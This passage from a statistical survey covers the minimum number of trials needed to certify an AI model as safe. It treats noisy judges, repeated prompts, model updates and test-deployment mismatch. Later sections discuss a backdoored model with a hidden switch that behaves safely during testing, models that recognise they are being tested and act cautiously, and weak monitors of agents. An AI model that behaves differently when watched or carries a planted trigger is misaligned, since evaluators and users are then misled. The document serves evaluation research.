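The full method needs 54% to 62% fewer items than the standard one. The middle column shows that most of this reduction comes from how the method combines grades from a finite pool. Predictions and guided choice together reduce the number of items by another 18% to 37%.

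The standard betting method, used as the baseline, also needs many items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester who fixes the number of items in advance can get an interval of the same width from 2,951 random items, whatever the failure rate and without any predictions. That is fewer than the full *CELEUS* method needs on any of the three benchmarks. Unlike the fixed-size approach, *CELEUS* lets the tester check the interval after every item and stop at any time.

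The method saves only on grading, because the tested model must answer every item in the pool before the method selects which answers to grade. It suits short chat answers but not agentic runs, which cost $168 each.

Adaptive methods can also lose their error guarantee in ways that are hard to notice. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same grades to divide the items into groups and to calculate the interval. *CELEUS* reports that in a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS's own intervals.

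### Choosing each trial from earlier results

An auditor who has seen a few failures on one topic will naturally ask more about it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows this. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, draws a case from it, and bets that the system performs below a threshold there. If the system meets the threshold in every such subgroup, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, so the test stays valid however the auditor changes topics.

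In one test, an auditor who already knew where to look found a system's deliberately degraded answers in part of chemistry within 15 to 25 cases. Another test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category, which is below the 83% threshold.

The lower bound shows that such an audit can be fast only when the agreement rates it must distinguish are far apart. Distinguishing 58% agreement from 83% yields 0.172 nats per case, so with α at 5%, an auditor who tests only the worst category still needs at least 17 cases on average. If that category had 80% agreement, the minimum would be about 980.

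An audit takes longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues set a search budget and prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used all of it, because the next case could always reveal a problem. A pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup. In their experiments, auditors with weaker, fixed strategies often passed systems that had such a subgroup.

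Adaptive choice doesn't escape the lower bound, but it does change the denominator. Let a safe model fail on question i with probability s_i and an unsafe model with probability u_i. The lemma of Kaufmann and colleagues allows for such choices, and no question can contribute more evidence than the most informative one, so

$$E_s[N] \ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)}{\max_i \mathrm{kl}(s_i, u_i)}$$

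If questions differ in cost, then by the same argument the minimum budget is the evidence required divided by the most evidence per dollar that any question provides. Suppose an expert campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. On a safe model, it yields as much evidence as about 560 plain trials with success rates of 2% on an unsafe model and 1% on a safe one. If both tests separate the same safe and unsafe models, the campaign gives more evidence per dollar as long as it costs less than those trials.

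The formula assumes that the tester knows how the unsafe model would behave. But many unsafe models are possible, and a question that exposes one may reveal nothing about another. The tester then has to divide the trials among questions to get as much evidence as possible against the unsafe model that is hardest to rule out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove the minimum number of trials this takes for milestone tests in which the agent always fails. They also show that a plan fixed in advance comes within k trials of that minimum, where k is the number of milestones. Adapting the plan to earlier results gains almost nothing in that case, because every result is the same.

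For the medical chatbot, dose questions are the most informative if all failures involve doses, but they give no evidence about failures on other questions. The best plan for the certify-only test uses about a quarter of its trials for dose questions and needs at least 440 trials in total, compared with 960 for plain sampling. If the tester could safely ask only dose questions, 82 trials would be enough.

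## When the assumptions behind the bound fail

The minimum number of trials rests on four assumptions: the judge scores every answer correctly, the trials are independent, the model's failure rate stays the same throughout the test, and the test inputs resemble those the model will meet in use. Real tests violate all four to some extent. Testers can often compensate by running more trials if they know how large the violations are, but otherwise a certificate of safety may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

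### Judges that make mistakes

An automatic judge misses some failures and flags some clean answers. Let s be its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and f its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a clean answer. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge then reports failures at the rate

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p) = f + (s - f)\,p$$

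With s = 90% and f = 2%, the judge flags 2.88% of answers from a model that fails 1% of the time and 3.76% from a model that fails 2% of the time. The test now has to tell these two rates apart instead of 1% and 2%, which raises the floor for a safe model from about 850 trials to 2,280. The table gives the floor for several judges with known error rates, with α and β at 5%.

| Sensitivity s | False-positive rate f | Flagged if p = 1% | Flagged if p = 2% | Minimum trials on a safe model |
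|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 850 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.90% | 1.80% | 945 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.98% | 3.96% | 1,920 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.88% | 3.76% | 2,280 |
| 90% | 10% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 8,320 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 4,300 |

False alarms account for most of the increase in the lower bound, because a safe model gives 99 clean answers for every failure, and any of those answers can be wrongly flagged. Even at f = 2%, more than two thirds of the flags on a safe model are false. False alarms barely narrow the gap between the two models' flag rates, but they roughly triple the variance of a trial on a safe model and double it on an unsafe one, so the lower bound on the number of trials more than doubles.

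All these floors assume that the tester knows s and f. If the tester knows only that f lies between 2% and 3%, it can become impossible to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, however many trials are run, because both can be flagged at the same rate. For example, a judge with f = 2% flags 3.76% of an unsafe model's answers, and a judge with f = 2.89% flags the same share of a safe model's answers.

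The usual correction solves the equation for p and plugs in estimates of s and f from answers that people have labelled:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{obs}} - \hat{f}}{\hat{s} - \hat{f}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it works only if the judge does better than guessing, so that s exceeds f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when s − f is small. When failures are rare, the estimate can be unreliable even if s − f is large, because the tester has to know f to well within one percentage point. Estimating an f of 2% to within 0.45 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,700 clean answers with human labels. That is more than four times the 850 answers people would have to grade to run the ideal test without a judge.

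Calibration sets are often far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. This was not a safety task, but the error rates are close to those in the example. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%.

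A judge's error rate also depends on the material it judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, and the judge's error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. For MovieLens, one error rate was estimated from three labelled items, and correcting for the judge's errors gave impossible negative rates in three cases out of four. A judge calibrated on one model's answers may also do worse on another's, so reusing a calibration adds the assumption that the judge errs equally often on both.

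*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labelling effort between the judge's two error rates to shorten the confidence interval. When failures are rare, nearly all the labels should go to clean answers.

When f is small, it takes less work to have people check every answer the judge flags. This removes the false alarms and reduces the lower bound to 945 trials, of which people would check only about 27 if the model is safe. The judge still misses some failures, but the tester needs to know s much less precisely than f. The estimate of s would have to be off by a factor of two for the tester to confuse a safe model with an unsafe one. For example, if the tester believes that s is 90% but it is really 45%, people will confirm flags on 0.9% of an unsafe model's answers, which is the rate the tester expects from a safe one. The 70 similar pairs in the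 peer-review study were enough to put s between roughly 77% and 94%.

Errors of that size do occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a judge never raised a false alarm and the tester treated its labels as correct, a model that failed 5% of the time would appear to fail 1% of the time, and the SPRT would certify it 96% of the time. The paper concludes that a judged failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. That is right if s is unknown. If s were known to be 20%, clean results would still limit the true rate, but the rule of three would need five times as many of them.

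Khosravi and Huo avoid the problem by defining a failure as whatever their automatic check flags. They say their guarantee covers nothing outside that check, and they leave judges with known error rates as an open question.

### Repeated samples from the same prompt

A tester who is short of prompts can run each one ten times, but this gives less than ten times as much evidence, because a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause another.

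Let m be the number of samples per prompt and ρ the correlation between two samples from the same prompt. The variance of the total number of failures is then larger than for independent trials by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

Each of the m samples from a prompt adds its own variance to the total, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other m − 1 samples. If ρ is zero, repeating a prompt is as informative as using a new one. If ρ is one, the model either always fails on a given prompt or never does, so repeating the prompt adds no information.

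With 10 samples per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which raises the floor in the running example from 850 trials to about 3,150, from 315 prompts. A correlation this large can easily arise. If one prompt in 30 causes a failure on 30% of runs and the rest never do, the failure rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.29. Repeated sampling reduces the number of prompts needed from 850 to 315, but additional samples per prompt soon add little. At ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of samples from one prompt is equivalent to only 3.3 independent trials.

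Ignoring the correlation also breaks the error guarantee. In the running example, the SPRT certifies a model after 291 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent, an unsafe model passes all 291 only 0.3% of the time. Suppose instead that one prompt in 15 causes a failure on 30% of runs and the rest never do, which makes the failure rate 2%. If the tester runs every prompt ten times, the 291 trials cover only 30 prompts, and the model passes all 291 trials 14% of the time. That is almost three times the total error the test allows, and it excludes unsafe models that the test certifies after more trials.

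*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports results from running 90 prompts 100 times each at the least random setting. Google's Gemma 3N failed in 19.5% of the 9,000 runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. If ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 290 independent trials, and the standard error would be 2.3 points. The paper doesn't report ρ, which may well be higher because answers vary so little at that setting. It describes independence as a practical approximation and warns that correlation makes its uncertainty estimates optimistic. For its comparison across temperatures, it calculates intervals by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for correlation between repeats.

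It also reports that estimates settle down after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, as one would expect. This shows only that the failure rates of those 90 prompts are well estimated. The failure rate across all the prompts the test could have drawn is still uncertain.

The paper's main contrast is harder to interpret. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 when each prompt ran three times, but 100 runs per prompt showed the 19.5% failure rate. Three runs per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only less precisely. The long run would average about 0.88 under the short run's scoring, which gives half marks for answers that don't clearly refuse. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so something else about the two runs, such as the judging, probably differed too.

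Prompts can be related even when each runs only once. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often write prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. She cautions that dividing by the design effect is only a rough guide, because it corrects the variance but not the rest of the distribution. For exact limits, she recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the failure rate vary between groups of prompts.

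She also shows how a report can leave the unit unclear. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 describes 328 prompts with five sampled responses each, and says that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If the unit is the prompt, the rate is 4 out of 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number could be from 4 to 20.

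The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit. The simplest version draws a fresh prompt for every trial and runs it once. The trials are then independent whatever ρ is, and the original floor applies. If prompts are scarce, the tester can run each one several times and enter the average as a single score between 0 and 1, which the betting test accepts. The best number of repeats depends on what a prompt costs:

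$$m \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of one run}} \times \frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}}$$

At ρ = 0.3, the best number of runs per prompt is about seven if a new prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, and one or two if they cost the same. When prompts are written from templates, each template counts as one independent unit.

### Models that change during the test

Developers update models, sometimes every week, and an update can change p between trials. If the model is unsafe on every trial, no bet is ever favourable, so the betting test's error guarantee holds however often the developer updates the model. Khosravi and Huo rely on this for their hospital chatbot. The guarantee also holds for the conservative SPRT, which places the same bets with a fixed stake.

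So the e-process remains valid, but its certificate is evidence only against the model having been unsafe throughout the test. It doesn't show that the model is safe now. A tester can certify a model with a 0.1% failure rate within about 320 trials, and an update the next day can raise the rate to 5%. The certificate was correct when issued, but it is no longer evidence about the model in use. If the tester keeps testing and betting with the stake that is best for a 1% failure rate, wealth falls from 20 units back to about one within roughly 120 trials, which is a useful warning that the tester would miss by stopping at the certificate.

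Khosravi and Huo prove that their certificates stay true only if whatever was safe stays safe. Where that might not hold, they restart the test at scheduled times and cancel all earlier certificates. Each restart adds another chance of issuing a false certificate, so the j-th test period gets only a share 6/(π²j²) of the total allowed error. These shares add up to one, so the total error stays within its limit however many restarts there are.

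However, later certificates take longer. Suppose the total error budget in the running example is 5% and the model has a 1% failure rate. The minimum for a single certificate is then about 1,120 trials in the first period, 2,600 in the tenth and 3,650 in the fifty-second, which is a year into a weekly schedule. If a regulator accepts a 5% error for each version separately, the minimum stays at 960.

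The test also needs enough answers between restarts to reach a decision. Khosravi and Huo recommend periods of 1,000 to 2,000 answers, or 200 to 500 when updates are more aggressive. In the running example, the shorter periods would usually restart the test before it could certify a model near the safe rate.

If the failure rate drifts slowly, testers can add an allowance to the guaranteed limit. If they can be sure that the rate rises by no more than half a percentage point within a period, the limit goes up by at most that much. They can't get that assurance from the test record. Freezing the model and the judge until the test ends is more reliable, as long as the developer then releases the version that was tested.

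### Test inputs unlike those in use

A certificate covers only how the model behaves under the conditions of the test. Even when the judge's accuracy is known, the prompts are independent and the model is frozen, a tester who estimates p as precisely as the number of trials allows may still learn little about what users will see.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large the gap can be for a model with a hidden switch that certain inputs turn on. When the switch is off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The switch turns on for at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of deployment inputs. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

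Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs that turn on the switch and inputs that don't, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs n inputs drawn at random from the test distribution, which Srivastava calls passive testing, and then estimates the harm in deployment. For any method of estimation, the average error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

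The proof compares the two models. With probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the test inputs turns on the switch, and the models produce the same record. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so any estimate based on that record is wrong by at least half of δL for one of them. If the model being tested is equally likely to be either one, the estimate is wrong by that much at least half the time, which gives the factor of one quarter.

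For instance, suppose the switch turns on for 0.1% of test inputs and half of deployment inputs, and the model fails whenever it is on. After 850 trials, the average error is still at least 5.3 percentage points, although the test is meant to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The tester needs 1,000 trials on average to see the switch turn on for the first time, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

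No stopping rule fixes this, because a stopping rule can use only the record so far. Each clean trial provides about ε nats of evidence against the hidden switch, so the length of the test depends on ε and not on δ, which determines the harm. If the switch never turns on in testing, the trials provide no evidence about it, however long the test runs.

Running the test for longer solves only part of the problem. In the example, a tester who sees the switch turn on will correctly find that the model fails on 0.1% of test inputs. The SPRT certifies such a model after about 310 trials on average, which is correct for the test distribution, but the model fails half the time in use. The tester can't determine δ from the test data, so they need another source of information about how common the failing inputs will be in use.

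Srivastava's bound is for the worst case, and he says it doesn't imply that typical models have such a switch. It also assumes that the tester doesn't choose inputs to look for the switch. A tester who thinks of snow can test on snowy roads, and one testing a medical chatbot can concentrate on dose questions. For testers who choose their inputs, he proves a second bound, in which the inputs that trigger the switch are spread so evenly that every query has the same chance ε of finding one. But those inputs are just as rare in deployment, on average, so the bound on the error is only about εL/4, or 0.025 percentage points in the example.

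Srivastava needs cryptography to make a switch both impossible to find and common in use. Deployment inputs then carry something like a secret password that the tester can't produce. This describes a deliberately planted back door better than an accidental one. He notes that the result no longer holds if the tester can compute the function that the model uses to check the password.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which would work much like a hidden switch. Kaur argues that if the model then adopts a single cautious policy, every test result depends on the model only through that policy. By the data-processing inequality, the results together can't reveal more about the model than the policy does. Extra trials would measure the cautious behaviour more precisely.

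Kaur measured how closely test inputs resemble real ones by comparing two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale based on shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. She points out that the queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers write. She knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

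If the mismatch has a known limit that is small enough, a tester can allow for it by certifying a lower failure rate. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and deployment distributions assign to any set of inputs. The failure rate in deployment is then at most p + τ. If τ is one percentage point, claiming a rate below 2% in deployment requires certifying a rate below 1% in testing. A model that fails 1% of the time, the safe rate in the running example, could no longer pass. If τ is two percentage points or more, no test result supports the claim. Drawing test inputs from recent deployment logs probably keeps τ smaller than using any benchmark would, but a new product has no logs, and users change what they ask.

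Srivastava suggests looking inside the model with a probe that detects when the switch is on. His guarantee for this method requires samples from deployment. With a probe as accurate as the judge in the earlier example, it takes about 1.3 million samples to estimate the harm to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester who can score the harm in each deployment sample can get the same precision by averaging about 18,400 scores. The probe would be more useful for finding the inputs that turn on the switch than for measuring how much harm they cause.

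### Why the floor is still useful

Every real test breaks some of these assumptions, but the floor is still useful to a regulator because a plan with fewer trials than the floor would fail even under the ideal conditions they describe. A judge's errors and the correlation between repeated samples can only add to the number of trials needed, and drift and mismatch give the tester no extra evidence about the model that people will use.

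A plan to use AdvBench's 520 prompts to tell a rate of 1% from 2%, with 5% error rates on both sides, falls short of the 850-trial lower bound even before accounting for judge errors or the source of the prompts. A better stopping rule won't fix this. A plan with 1,000 trials meets the bound but may still be far too small. With ten samples per prompt and a judge that has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, the bound rises from 850 to about 8,400 trials if the judge's labels are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example.
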